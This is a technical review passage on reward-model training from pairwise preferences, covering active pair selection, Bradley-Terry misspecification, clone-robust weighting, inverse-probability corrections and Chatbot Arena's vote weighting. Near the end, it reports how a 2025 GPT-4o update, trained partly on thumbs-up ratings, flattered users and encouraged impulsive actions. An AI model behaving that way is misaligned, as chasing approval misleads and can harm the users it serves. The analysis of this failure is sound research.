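Active selection might therefore make fragile training more stable, but the evidence is mixed. It also avoided a large drop for Llama-3.2-3B on harmlessness with DeBERTa as the judge. But on general instructions with the same judge, active selection reduced Llama's accuracy by 9.4 points, while random sampling raised it by 1.1. Each setting had only three runs, so one collapsed run can determine which method appears better.

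Each cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random sampling, about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify for such small benefits. They are probably right for simulated raters, since the developer could use the same computing time to get more labels. The extra time would matter less with human raters, because even one cycle for each of the 625 training steps would add about 30 hours on one GPU, which costs little compared with thousands of human labels. The larger problem is that the selected labels were often no better than random ones.

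### Why the experiments disagree

The pool of candidates is probably one of the main differences between the experiments. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the chosen and rejected responses differ by about 1 point out of 5 in a random pair and by 2.8 points in DRTS's pairs. Restricting the pool to its 15 largest models made DRTS substantially worse, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest nearly matched the full 30. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from one policy, so there were probably fewer contrasts to find.

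DRTS and the two-step selector both look for wide gaps, so that preference alone can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. They also predict the gaps differently. DRTS uses networks built on a strong reward model and accounts for their uncertainty. The two-step selector uses the policy's own implicit reward, which contains no information at the start and may be inaccurate later, so two responses with a wide predicted gap may differ little in quality.

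*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient of the policy's implicit reward for each response and chooses pairs whose gradient differences point in directions that earlier labels haven't covered. It updates its record of covered directions after every pick, even within a batch, which discourages near-duplicates much as BAL-PM does. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise be favoured. Lin and colleagues report that this method outperforms existing ones. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selector and that methods based on diversity might behave differently.

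Which rule looks best also depends on whether the goal is an accurate reward model or a good policy. InfoMax had a slightly higher reward-model score than random sampling but a much smaller policy gain. Choosing the widest predicted gaps did poorly in Shen and colleagues' ranking tests, while DeltaUCB, which also seeks wide gaps, did well on RewardBench 2. This difference might be partly because the ranking tests used 500 responses from one model, and ranking those requires finer distinctions than telling a good response from a bad one.

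Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretraining leaves active selection little to improve. Muldrew and colleagues found gains with much smaller models, which fits this explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Tülu model that benefited from DRTS has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the policies for which random sampling was hard to beat.

### Simulated raters and human raters

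Most of these experiments use simulated raters, partly because paying people to relabel the data for every method and run would be very expensive. The rater in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. It scores each response separately at a temperature of 0, so it should give the same pair the same label every time. On AlpacaEval, it agreed with human choices 62.7% of the time. Even a perfect rater would disagree with some human choices, because people also disagree with one another.

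A noiseless simulated rater makes close pairs look more useful than they would be with human raters. If the true gap is 0.2, about 55% of human raters choose the better response, and it takes about 270 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time. With a noiseless rater that has the same reward, one label is enough to show which response is better. Pairs with wide gaps lose much less of their usefulness with human raters, since 95% of them choose the better response at a gap of 3. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain why DTS and MaxMinLCB failed, and human raters might well make them worse.

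Simulated raters also make systematic mistakes, which can go unnoticed if the same model supplies the labels and judges the result. The empty responses from Gemma-2B are an extreme example. Such mistakes are as common in a random sample as in the pool, but active selection could make them more or less common, depending on whether the selector tends to choose pairs the rater gets wrong.

Recorded human labels avoid part of this problem, because results based on them, such as Zhao and Jun's and those for BAL-PM, include the errors and disagreements of real people. But the original raters labelled whatever mixture of comparisons the developers gave them, not pairs that an algorithm had picked for being difficult. Replaying their labels can't show whether a queue of difficult pairs would make raters slower, more tired or less careful.

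Counting labels can overstate the savings from active selection, because people tend to take longer to choose when their preference is weak. A method that favours close pairs may therefore need more rater time per label. If it needs a third fewer labels but each takes 50% longer, it saves no time. A developer can test this by mixing actively chosen and random comparisons in the same queue and recording how long each takes. They can then train one reward model on each set, using equal hours of rater time, and compare the models on a separate random sample of human choices.

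## Why the fitted reward depends on which pairs were compared

With unlimited labels, active selection and random sampling would lead to the same reward model, as long as the comparisons in each linked all the responses and the model could reproduce the raters' preference probabilities exactly. Often no setting of the model's parameters can do this, and the model is then called misspecified. A misspecified model must get some of the probabilities wrong, and it tends to make its smallest errors on the comparisons that appear most often in the data. More labels from the same mixture of comparisons don't fix this, because they only bring the model closer to the best fit for that mixture.

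### Sources of misspecification

One reason the fitted reward depends on which pairs were compared is that groups of raters disagree. Suppose half the raters see a reward gap of 4 between responses A and B and another gap of 4 between B and C, while the other half choose at random. Each half follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When the developer pools their labels, A beats B 74% of the time and B beats C 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two rates predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the actual rate is 75% because half the raters still choose at random.

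Raters may also notice some differences more easily than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models each label as the true gap between two outputs multiplied by the attention that raters pay to it. In one of its examples, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better output in every pair, but if raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%.

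The reward model may lack the features it needs to predict raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the correct response 90% of the time, whatever its length, but the model can detect only which response is longer. If the correct response is longer in 70% of the pairs, raters prefer the longer response 66% of the time, and the model learns to reward length. If the correct response is longer in only 30% of the pairs, the model learns to penalise length by the same amount.

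Real reward models have far more features than this, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The same weights also determine the scores in all the other comparisons, and fitting those may reduce the loss more. This can't happen if each response's score can vary independently and the labels cover every pair.

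Near-duplicate responses also cause problems, because raters judge them differently from other pairs and because they take up too much of the sample. Preferences can also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

### Three responses, two rankings

Suppose response A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. Raters who are each perfectly consistent can produce these figures if they disagree with one another. For example, out of every ten raters, three might rank the responses A > B > C, three B > C > A, three C > A > B, and one C > B > A. Six of the ten then put A above B, six put B above C, and seven put C above A.

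Let $w_{AB}$, $w_{BC}$ and $w_{CA}$ be the shares of comparisons that go to each pair, and $\hat p$ the model's predictions. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For A, this means

$$0.6\,w_{AB} + 0.3\,w_{CA} = \hat p_{AB}\,w_{AB} + (1-\hat p_{CA})\,w_{CA}.$$

With the corresponding equations for B and C, it follows that the model's error on each pair, multiplied by the pair's share, is the same all the way round the circle:

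$$w_{AB}(0.6-\hat p_{AB}) = w_{BC}(0.6-\hat p_{BC}) = w_{CA}(0.7-\hat p_{CA}).$$

A rarely compared pair therefore gets a large error. If the first two pairs have equal shares, B's score lies halfway between the others. A's score then exceeds B's by the same amount, $d$, that B's exceeds C's, so $\hat p_{AB} = \hat p_{BC} = \sigma(d)$ and $\hat p_{CA} = \sigma(-2d)$.

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the equation is $0.6 - \sigma(d) = 0.7 - \sigma(-2d)$, so $d = -0.13$. If the pairs get 45%, 45% and 10% of the comparisons, the equation becomes $0.45\,(0.6-\sigma(d)) = 0.10\,(0.7-\sigma(-2d))$, so $d = 0.15$.

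| | Raters | Fit with equal shares | Fit with 45%, 45%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 47% | 54% |
| B beats C | 60% | 47% | 54% |
| C beats A | 70% | 57% | 42% |
| Ranking | none | C, B, A | A, B, C |

The second mixture reverses the ranking, although no rater has changed their mind. All three scores are equal when the pair C and A makes up 20% of the mixture. C ranks first above that share, and A ranks first below it.

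Taking a majority vote on each pair before training doesn't solve the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this and treat the minority votes as noise. In the majority labels here, A would always beat B, B would always beat C and C would always beat A. With equal shares, the three responses would then tie. With the second mixture, the ranking would still be A, B, C, but with steps of 1.34 instead of 0.15.

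Ordinary sampling can easily produce the second mixture. For example, a policy might write B 69% of the time and A and C 15% of the time each. If the developer draws two responses independently and discards identical pairs, 45% of the remaining comparisons are between A and B, 45% are between B and C, and 10% are between A and C.

### The general theorem

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted reward must depend on which pairs were compared whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They assume unlimited labels, a reward that can give each response any score, and pairs drawn independently from one policy $\pi$. If the best-fitting reward under $\pi$ gets any pair's preference probability wrong, another policy that covers the same responses will have a different best-fitting reward.

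The proof starts from what the fit does get right. The derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to the score of a response $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi(y)\,\big[P(y \succ \pi) - \hat P(y \succ \pi)\big].$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the true chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi$, and $\hat P(y \succ \pi)$ is the fitted model's prediction of that chance. The derivative is zero at the best fit, so the model matches every response's average win rate against $\pi$, even if it is wrong about individual pairs.

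Suppose the model is wrong about how often $y$ beats $y'$. Let $\pi'$ be a new policy that halves the old policy's probability for every response except $y'$ and gives the freed probability to $y'$. The win rate of $y$ against $\pi'$ is the average of its win rates against the old policy and against $y'$. The model predicts only the first of these correctly, so the old reward gives the wrong win rate against $\pi'$. The best fit under $\pi'$ must predict that win rate correctly, so it is a different reward.

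In the three-response example, the starting policy writes each response a third of the time. The fitted reward correctly gives A an average win rate of 47%, but it predicts that A beats B 47% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. The new policy writes B two thirds of the time and A and C a sixth each. A's true win rate against this policy is 53%, while the old reward still predicts 47%, so the new fit has to raise A's reward.

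Voting theorists call the average win rate the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in exact order of their Borda scores against the sampling distribution. Under the uniform policy, the scores are 47% for A, 50% for B and 53% for C. Under the policy that mostly writes B, the order reverses, with A at 53%, B at 50% and C at 47%. A response's reward therefore depends partly on which responses it is compared with. Ranking by Borda score also tends to favour compromises that do fairly well against everything over responses that some raters love and others hate.

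### When sampling affects only precision

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the problem disappears. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show this by splitting the expected loss into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true preference} \,\|\, \text{predicted preference})\big].$$

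The KL divergence is zero when the prediction for a pair is exactly right and positive otherwise. If some setting of the parameters gets every pair right, it minimises the average no matter how often each pair appears. If no setting does, the fitted reward is a compromise in which frequently compared pairs have more influence. Xing shows that when preferences are near 50%, the fitted scores closely approximate a least-squares fit to the log-odds of raters' choices that weights each pair by its sampling share.

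If A beat C 69% of the time in the example, instead of losing 70% of the time, the log-odds would add up, since two steps of about 0.41 make 0.81, and every mixture of pairs would lead to the same scores. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the gap between A and C would be 0.095 if the three pairs had equal shares and 0.115 if the shares were 45%, 45% and 10%. If raters never compared A with C directly, it would rise only to 0.129, because both are compared with B.

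The fitted reward depends on how the compared pairs link outputs, because the loss contains no information about other pairs except what the model can infer from the compared ones. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as the smallest value of a ratio across any two reward functions the model could learn. The numerator is how much the two functions' predicted gaps differ on the compared pairs, and the denominator is how much the functions differ on the target distribution. If connectivity is near zero, two quite different rewards can look almost the same on the labelled data.

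They computed a version of this for real datasets by training simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each and testing them on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from an existing reward model. Models trained on HH-RLHF, which has low connectivity to the test prompts, were 74.0% accurate, compared with 78.4% for SHP, which has the highest connectivity. Models trained on UltraFeedback's own training data, which has lower connectivity than SHP but wider gaps between responses, were the most accurate, at 82.2%. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so connectivity may not explain all of the differences in accuracy.

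Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic data to separate imprecision from misspecification. They trained a small network on preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model and on altered preferences that violated it but had the same best fit. As the number of labels grew from 128 to about 131,000, the scores moved towards this shared best fit in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. A developer who checked only whether the scores settled down would not have noticed the misspecification.

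Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses look like independent draws from a "good" and a "bad" distribution. They warn that it may fail if someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then closely related.

### Near-copies and clone-robust weights

Language models often give the same answer in many wordings, and the number of wordings can change the reward. In the three-response example, suppose the pool contains nine paraphrases of B and two each of A and C, and raters compare every pair equally often. Paraphrases of the same response beat each other half the time, so we can ignore those pairs. That leaves 18 pairs of A and B, 18 of B and C, and four of A and C. The shares are again 45%, 45% and 10%, so C falls from first place to last just because the pool has more wordings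 of B.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of one response barely changes any of the scores. The paper proves that the standard method isn't robust, using three groups of raters who each follow the Bradley-Terry model. When the groups are pooled, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. A has the highest average win rate at 53%. Adding an exact copy of C gives A a second opponent it tends to lose to and B a second one it tends to beat, so B moves into first place with 53.5% and A drops to 51%.

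Their remedy is a weighted likelihood. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$ equal to the share of the whole space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample. The loss on a pair is then multiplied by the weights of both responses:

$$L_w = -\sum_{y,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

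The last term is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite.

Suppose the possible responses fill a square and the sample contains three of its corners. The corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. If a new response is added very near one of those two, it and its neighbour have a combined weight of 0.42, while the other corners fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copies mostly share the weight that one response had before, instead of doubling it. In the paraphrase example, if the three answers occupy regions of equal size, the weights restore the ranking C, B, A. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust if raters' rewards change smoothly from one response to the next.

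The researchers tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard training, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted likelihood, the scores hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to make near-copies matter, and they say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

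The method also replaces one choice with others. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how the developer represents responses as points, measures distance, and defines the region of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, that region was a unit cube in the space of a text-embedding model. In such a space, a strange response with no neighbours could get a very large weight even if no policy would produce anything like it.

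### How badly Bradley-Terry fits real raters

The largest test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), used 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. It tested whether the votes follow the Bradley-Terry rule that A's odds against B and B's odds against C determine A's odds against C. This rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, the principle that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

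This rule fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B wins 64.7% of the votes between it and Llama 3 8B, not counting ties, but the two models' results against the same other models imply only 60.3%. To measure this more generally, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the number by which the score gap between two related models must be multiplied to match the votes. This multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

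A likely explanation is that people judge nearly identical answers on the few details that differ, while a choice between very different answers depends more on taste. Votes were more decisive between models with similar wording. But related models also tied more often, and counting every tie in the analysis reduced the multiplier for versions to 1.21.

These errors have little effect on the overall ranking. Correcting for them moved no model by more than 8 points on Arena's rating scale and did not reverse the order of any two closely related models. They matter more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because ordinary scores put those odds about 9% too close to even.

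Circular preferences also seem to be a small part of Arena votes. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 models and split the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a circular part that they can't. The circular part was 4.2% of the total, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, a difference unlikely to be chance. The misfit was 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise. The three-response example, with equal shares, has a misfit of 0.053 bits, at least 15 times as much. Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence for circular preferences.

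Arena results don't show that reward models have only small errors of this kind. Arena scores average over many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to one prompt. Averaging can create preference cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) that don't exist on any single prompt, but it can also hide prompts on which raters are sharply divided. A test that fits a separate score for each model also can't detect errors caused by features that a reward network lacks.

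Bakshi and colleagues studied one dataset closer to reward-model training, in which people compared summaries. Votes between two summaries from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores predicted, although the effect was not clear in the training split alone. If the effect is real, the size of the fitted gaps depends on how many pairs come from a single policy. Switching from pairs of different models to on-policy pairs would then widen the gaps somewhat, even if the raters' opinions stayed the same.

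### Which sampling distribution is the right one?

Pooled comparisons can't recover the average of the raters' own rewards, whatever mixture of pairs is compared. Procaccia and colleagues prove this for any training method, even with unlimited labels. Suppose A beats B a third of the time. Every rater might prefer B by a reward difference of 0.69, or half might prefer B by 20 and the rest prefer A by 0.69, for an average of nearly 10 in B's favour. The votes would look the same in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that pooled comparisons produce a score shaped by the sampling, the model of the labels and the loss, rather than a neutral human preference.

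The developer therefore has to choose which alternatives a response should be judged against. The simplest choice is to compare all pairs in the pool equally often, which is reasonable if the developer has picked the pool carefully. If not, the reward depends on accidents such as how many models contributed responses and how often they produced the same response.

Another answer is to draw both responses from the deployed policy, so that the reward measures how often a response would beat what users currently get. This suits policy training quite well, since the aim is to improve on those responses. But the baseline changes whenever the policy does. In the three-response example, the response with the highest average win rate is A when the policy mostly writes B, C when it mostly writes A, and B when it mostly writes C. Repeated training could therefore cycle through the three responses.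 Keeping the old labels avoids this, but the policy's responses then become less like the ones that were labelled.

The choice of starting policy also affects the fitted reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which four responses to a prompt, sampled from the starting policy, fall into two groups. The raters' log-odds favour one group, but the fitted reward gives the other group the higher average score.

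The clone-robust weights are a third option, which counts every distinct answer equally, however many wordings it has. This suits a developer who wants the reward to reflect the range of possible answers and not how often the policy gives each one. It seems less suitable for predicting what users will prefer in practice, because it gives rare answers as much weight as common ones.

Munos and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing how often each pair is compared. They train a preference model that reads both responses and predicts which one raters will prefer, so it can represent preferences that form a circle. With enough labels and flexibility, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appears. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-response example, this policy writes A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%. If the developer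 used this policy to draw pairs of different responses for a Bradley-Terry reward model, 40% of the pairs would be A and B, 40% B and C, and 20% A and C, which is the turning point at which all the scores are equal. The approach still needs labels on the pairs that matter, and the researchers caution that their experiments don't show it to be better than ordinary RLHF.

For most developers who train a policy, the deployed policy is probably the best starting point, with near-copies merged or given less weight where they are easy to identify. A developer who wants scores to stay comparable across rounds needs a fixed reference mixture instead. Both kinds of developer can switch mixtures without new labels by weighting each comparison by the inverse of its probability of selection, provided every relevant pair could have been selected.

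A developer can use the same weights to check for misspecification. If the model is correct, fitting it under two different mixtures should give the same score gaps, apart from sampling error. If the gaps differ by more than that, or the ranking of important responses changes, the choice of mixture is affecting the reward, and the developer can inspect the pairs responsible to see whether raters disagree or the network is missing something.

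## Correcting for selection with inverse-probability weights

A developer who has labelled one mixture of comparisons can fit the reward model to another mixture by weighting the losses. Let $s(c)$ be the probability of comparison $c$ under the sampling distribution and $t(c)$ its probability under the target distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $s(c)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim t}[\ell(c)] = \sum_c t(c)\,\ell(c) = \sum_c s(c)\,\frac{t(c)}{s(c)}\,\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim s}[w(c)\,\ell(c)], \qquad w(c)=\frac{t(c)}{s(c)}.$$

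The left side is the loss the developer wants to minimise, and the right side is an average over the labels they have.

In the three-response example, the model ranked A first when 45% of the labels compared A with B, 45% compared B with C, and 10% compared C with A. If the target gives the three pairs equal shares, each A-B or B-C label gets a weight of 0.33/0.45 = 0.74 and each C-A label a weight of 0.33/0.10 = 3.33. With 1,000 labels, every pair has a weighted count of 333, and the fitted ranking returns to C, B, A, apart from sampling error. The weights change only the mixture, so the model's probability for each pair is still wrong.

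### Where the weights come from

The simplest weights use a selection probability that the developer set. If a program selects each comparison $c$ in a pool for labelling with probability $\pi(c)$, and the pool is the target, each labelled comparison gets weight $1/\pi(c)$.

Other weights are ratios of two policies. Ackermann and colleagues have labels on responses from the starting policy $\pi^1$ and want a reward model that is accurate for a later policy $\pi^i$. The distribution of prompts and the raters' preferences are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving

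$$w = \frac{\pi^i(a \mid x)\,\pi^i(b \mid x)}{\pi^1(a \mid x)\,\pi^1(b \mid x)}.$$

In the earlier coverage example, which graded responses from poor to excellent, a pair with one excellent and one good response has a weight of (0.30 × 0.40)/(0.01 × 0.09), or about 133, and a pair of two poor responses has a weight of 0.01. This formula assumes that raters saw two samples chosen without regard to quality. If the developer showed them the best and worst of eight, the weight must also include the probability that the other six fell between them.

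The developer can also estimate the weights from the data. Van Tulder and Loog (2022) warn in *On the reusability of samples in active learning* that estimating the density of a sample is difficult and can make the weights unreliable. But simple counts sometimes work better than the true probabilities. Suppose the C-A pair should have come up 100 times in 1,000 but came up 120. Weights based on the true probability give it a weighted count of 400, while weights based on the observed frequency give it the intended 333. Counting works for a few dozen pairs of models, but not for prompts that each appear once.

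### What unbiasedness requires

Let $S$ be 1 if the developer selects comparison $c$ for labelling and 0 otherwise, let $Y$ be the rater's choice, and let $\pi(c)$ be the recorded propensity. If $c$ comes from the target distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{S}{\pi(c)}\,\ell(c,Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{P(S=1\mid c)}{\pi(c)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c,Y)\mid c,\,S=1\big]\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c,Y)\big].$$

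This argument has four premises. First, the developer must have stated the target, because otherwise the outer average has no definite meaning. Second, everything in the target must have a nonzero probability of being selected, because the formula divides by $\pi(c)$. Third, the recorded propensities must be the real ones for the fraction to equal 1. Fourth, selection must not change how raters answer, so that the condition $S=1$ can be dropped from the inner average.

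If all four conditions hold, the weighted loss is unbiased for any fixed reward model. The fitted scores can still be inaccurate in a small sample, but they approach the best fit for the target as labels accumulate. The propensity may depend on earlier labels, as it does in active selection, provided the developer computes it before seeing the new label.

Weights of $1/\pi(c)$ make the sample represent the candidate pool, which may not resemble user traffic. If coding makes up 10% of the pool but 30% of traffic, each coding comparison needs a further factor of 3 to represent traffic.

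### Comparisons with no chance of selection

Many active methods always label the pairs with the highest scores. Each selected pair then has a propensity of 1, and every other pair has a propensity of 0. All the selected pairs get a weight of 1, so the weighted fit is identical to the unweighted one, and the missing pairs can't be detected from the weights.

Weights can correct for only one of the two selection rules from *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In the example with three responses of differing quality and uncertainty, DeltaUCB always picks B and C, so no weights can recover the other two pairs. DRTS draws random values and picks the three pairs 73%, 25% and 2% of the time. If each pair has an equal share of the target, the weights are 0.46, 1.3 and 17. A developer who prefers DeltaUCB could use it for 90% of labels and choose pairs uniformly at random for the rest. The two pairs that DeltaUCB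 never picks would then each have a 3.3% chance of selection and a weight of 10.

Nucleus sampling causes the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a language model with a softmax output gives every response some probability, so the starting policy covers anything a later policy writes. This holds for the full distribution, but not after top-$p$ removes the least likely tokens, such as the refusal in the earlier example, which had a 3% chance under the full policy. The correct weights for the other three opening words average 0.97 instead of 1, and the missing 0.03 is the refusal's probability. If the developer computes the weights from the full softmax probabilities instead, they all equal 1 and don't reveal the gap.

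The loss compounds over a long response. If the cut removes 2% of the probability at each of 200 tokens, only $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, of the full policy's responses could have appeared in the data. Many of the missing responses would differ by only a few unusual words from one that could have appeared, so the reward model may still score them sensibly. But that depends on the reward model generalising, which the weights don't guarantee.

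### Datasets without records

Developers often use comparisons that someone else collected. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that the responses may come from a different model or a mixture of models, so their probabilities are unknown. They suggest estimating the policy that generated the responses by fine-tuning a model on them.

Small errors in such an estimate can have large effects. If it is 1% too low at each of 200 tokens, the weight for that response is 7.5 times its correct value. A moderate error can also leave the original bias in place. Suppose the developer in the three-response example believes that 20% of the comparisons were between C and A, when the true share was 10%. After weighting, this pair makes up 18% of the total weight instead of a third. The ranking doesn't change until that share reaches 20%, so A stays first.

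Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, use the term "perfect logging" for data that records the probability of every choice. Storing this probability with each label takes almost no effort, while reconstructing it later may be impossible. The developer should also record any filtering. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3's reward model only on pairs with strong preferences. Because this selection happened after raters had answered, propensities computed beforehand cannot correct for it.

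### Users who choose what to rate

Product feedback usually violates the premise that selection does not change the answers. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of hate speech. People who use it are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the ratings overstate how highly readers in general would rate such posts. Assigning texts to readers at random removes this problem and makes the selection probabilities known.

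Suppose 1,000 users see a flattering response and half of them like it. If 10% of those who like it press thumbs-up and 2% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer gets 50 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, or 83% approval. The average chance of rating is 6%, but giving every rating a weight of 1/0.06 leaves approval at 83%. The correct weights are 10 for a thumbs-up and 50 for a thumbs-down, and the developer can't calculate them without knowing what the users who gave no rating thought.

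OpenAI used this kind of data in an update to GPT-4o that it released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

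Neither explanation concerns which users chose to rate. Self-selection may have contributed, but people may also like agreeable answers when they read them. Small A/B tests before the launch suggested that users liked the new model, although the company's metrics for such tests include the same thumbs ratings. If most users preferred flattery in the moment, even perfect weights would have produced a sycophantic model, because immediate preference was the wrong target. The developer would need to measure something else, such as whether users are still satisfied later.

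### Importance-weighted active learning

Active selection can satisfy the premises about propensities and still keep its advantages. The method in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) processes unlabelled examples one at a time. For each example, it computes a probability $p$ from the example and all the earlier labels, then requests the label with probability $p$. It gives each requested label a weight of $1/p$ and refits the model to the weighted labels.

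The method is for classifying examples into two categories, so it can be applied to comparisons, where the rater picks one response or the other. The algorithm keeps every model whose weighted loss so far is close to the best. It then sets $p$ to the largest difference in loss that any two of these models could have on the new example, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A difference of 0.8 gives an 80% chance of labelling and a weight of 1.25, while a difference of 0.05 gives a 5% chance and a weight of 20.

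A weight as large as 20 applies only to examples on which the remaining models nearly agree. The weighted difference between any two of them on one example is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, so a single label has a limited effect on the choice between them.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the weighted loss approaches the true loss for every model under consideration, as long as $p$ never falls below a fixed minimum. The method therefore finds the best available model even if none of them is correct. They also prove that, with their rule for setting $p$, the method never requires many more labels than ordinary random sampling, even without this minimum. If the rule estimates usefulness poorly, the developer wastes labels, but the weighted loss is still unbiased as long as the recorded probabilities are correct.

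Active methods may save only a modest number of labels on preference data. The number of labels needed includes a term proportional to the lowest loss any available model can achieve, and no active method can avoid this term. Raters disagree often enough that this loss is never close to zero.

The guarantee also doesn't fully carry over when someone reuses the labels to train a different model. Van Tulder and Loog point out that weights correct the averages but can't add detail in regions with few labels. A new reward model that depends on those regions may do worse than it would with a random sample. They conclude that no active method can produce labels that suit every later model. This matters to developers who expect to train several generations of reward models on the same comparisons.

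### How Chatbot Arena samples and weights its votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models rather than individual responses, but it is a well-documented example of weighted comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that picks model pair $a$ with probability

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a+1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}$ is the estimated variance of its weighted votes. The difference is how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

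To estimate how often one model beats another, Chiang and colleagues divide each win by the probability of picking that pair at the time, then average over all battles. Suppose a pair has a 2% chance of being picked for each of 10,000 battles, and one model wins 120 of the roughly 200 battles between them. Each win counts as 1/0.02 = 50, so the estimate is 120 × 50/10,000 = 60%. The estimator stays unbiased when the sampling rule changes, because each win is divided by the probability that applied to that battle.

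The scores come from a Bradley-Terry fit with the same weights:

$$\hat\xi = \arg\min_\xi \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\; \ell\big(H_t,\ \sigma(\xi_{A_{t,2}} - \xi_{A_{t,1}})\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the pair in battle $t$, $H_t$ is the vote and $\xi$ contains the models' scores. The weights make the target uniform over pairs of models. Without them, a model's score would depend partly on which opponents the sampling rule happened to favour, since the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly. With them, every opponent counts equally and the platform can change its rule without changing what the scores measure. The confidence intervals use a "sandwich" formula for the variance, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

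A uniform target is sensible for a public ranking but still somewhat arbitrary. For example, if a company lists five versions of its model, that family becomes a larger share of every other model's opponents. The weights also do not adjust for which prompts users type or for users who read both answers and leave without voting.

The platform has since changed both its sampling and its weights. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes roughly uniform sampling of public models, with new and leading models sampled more often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it adopted weights inversely proportional to how often battles appear. These weights are estimated rather than based on recorded probabilities. The change widened confidence intervals and led to more ties between models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the platform's open-source ranking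 code, includes this weighting.

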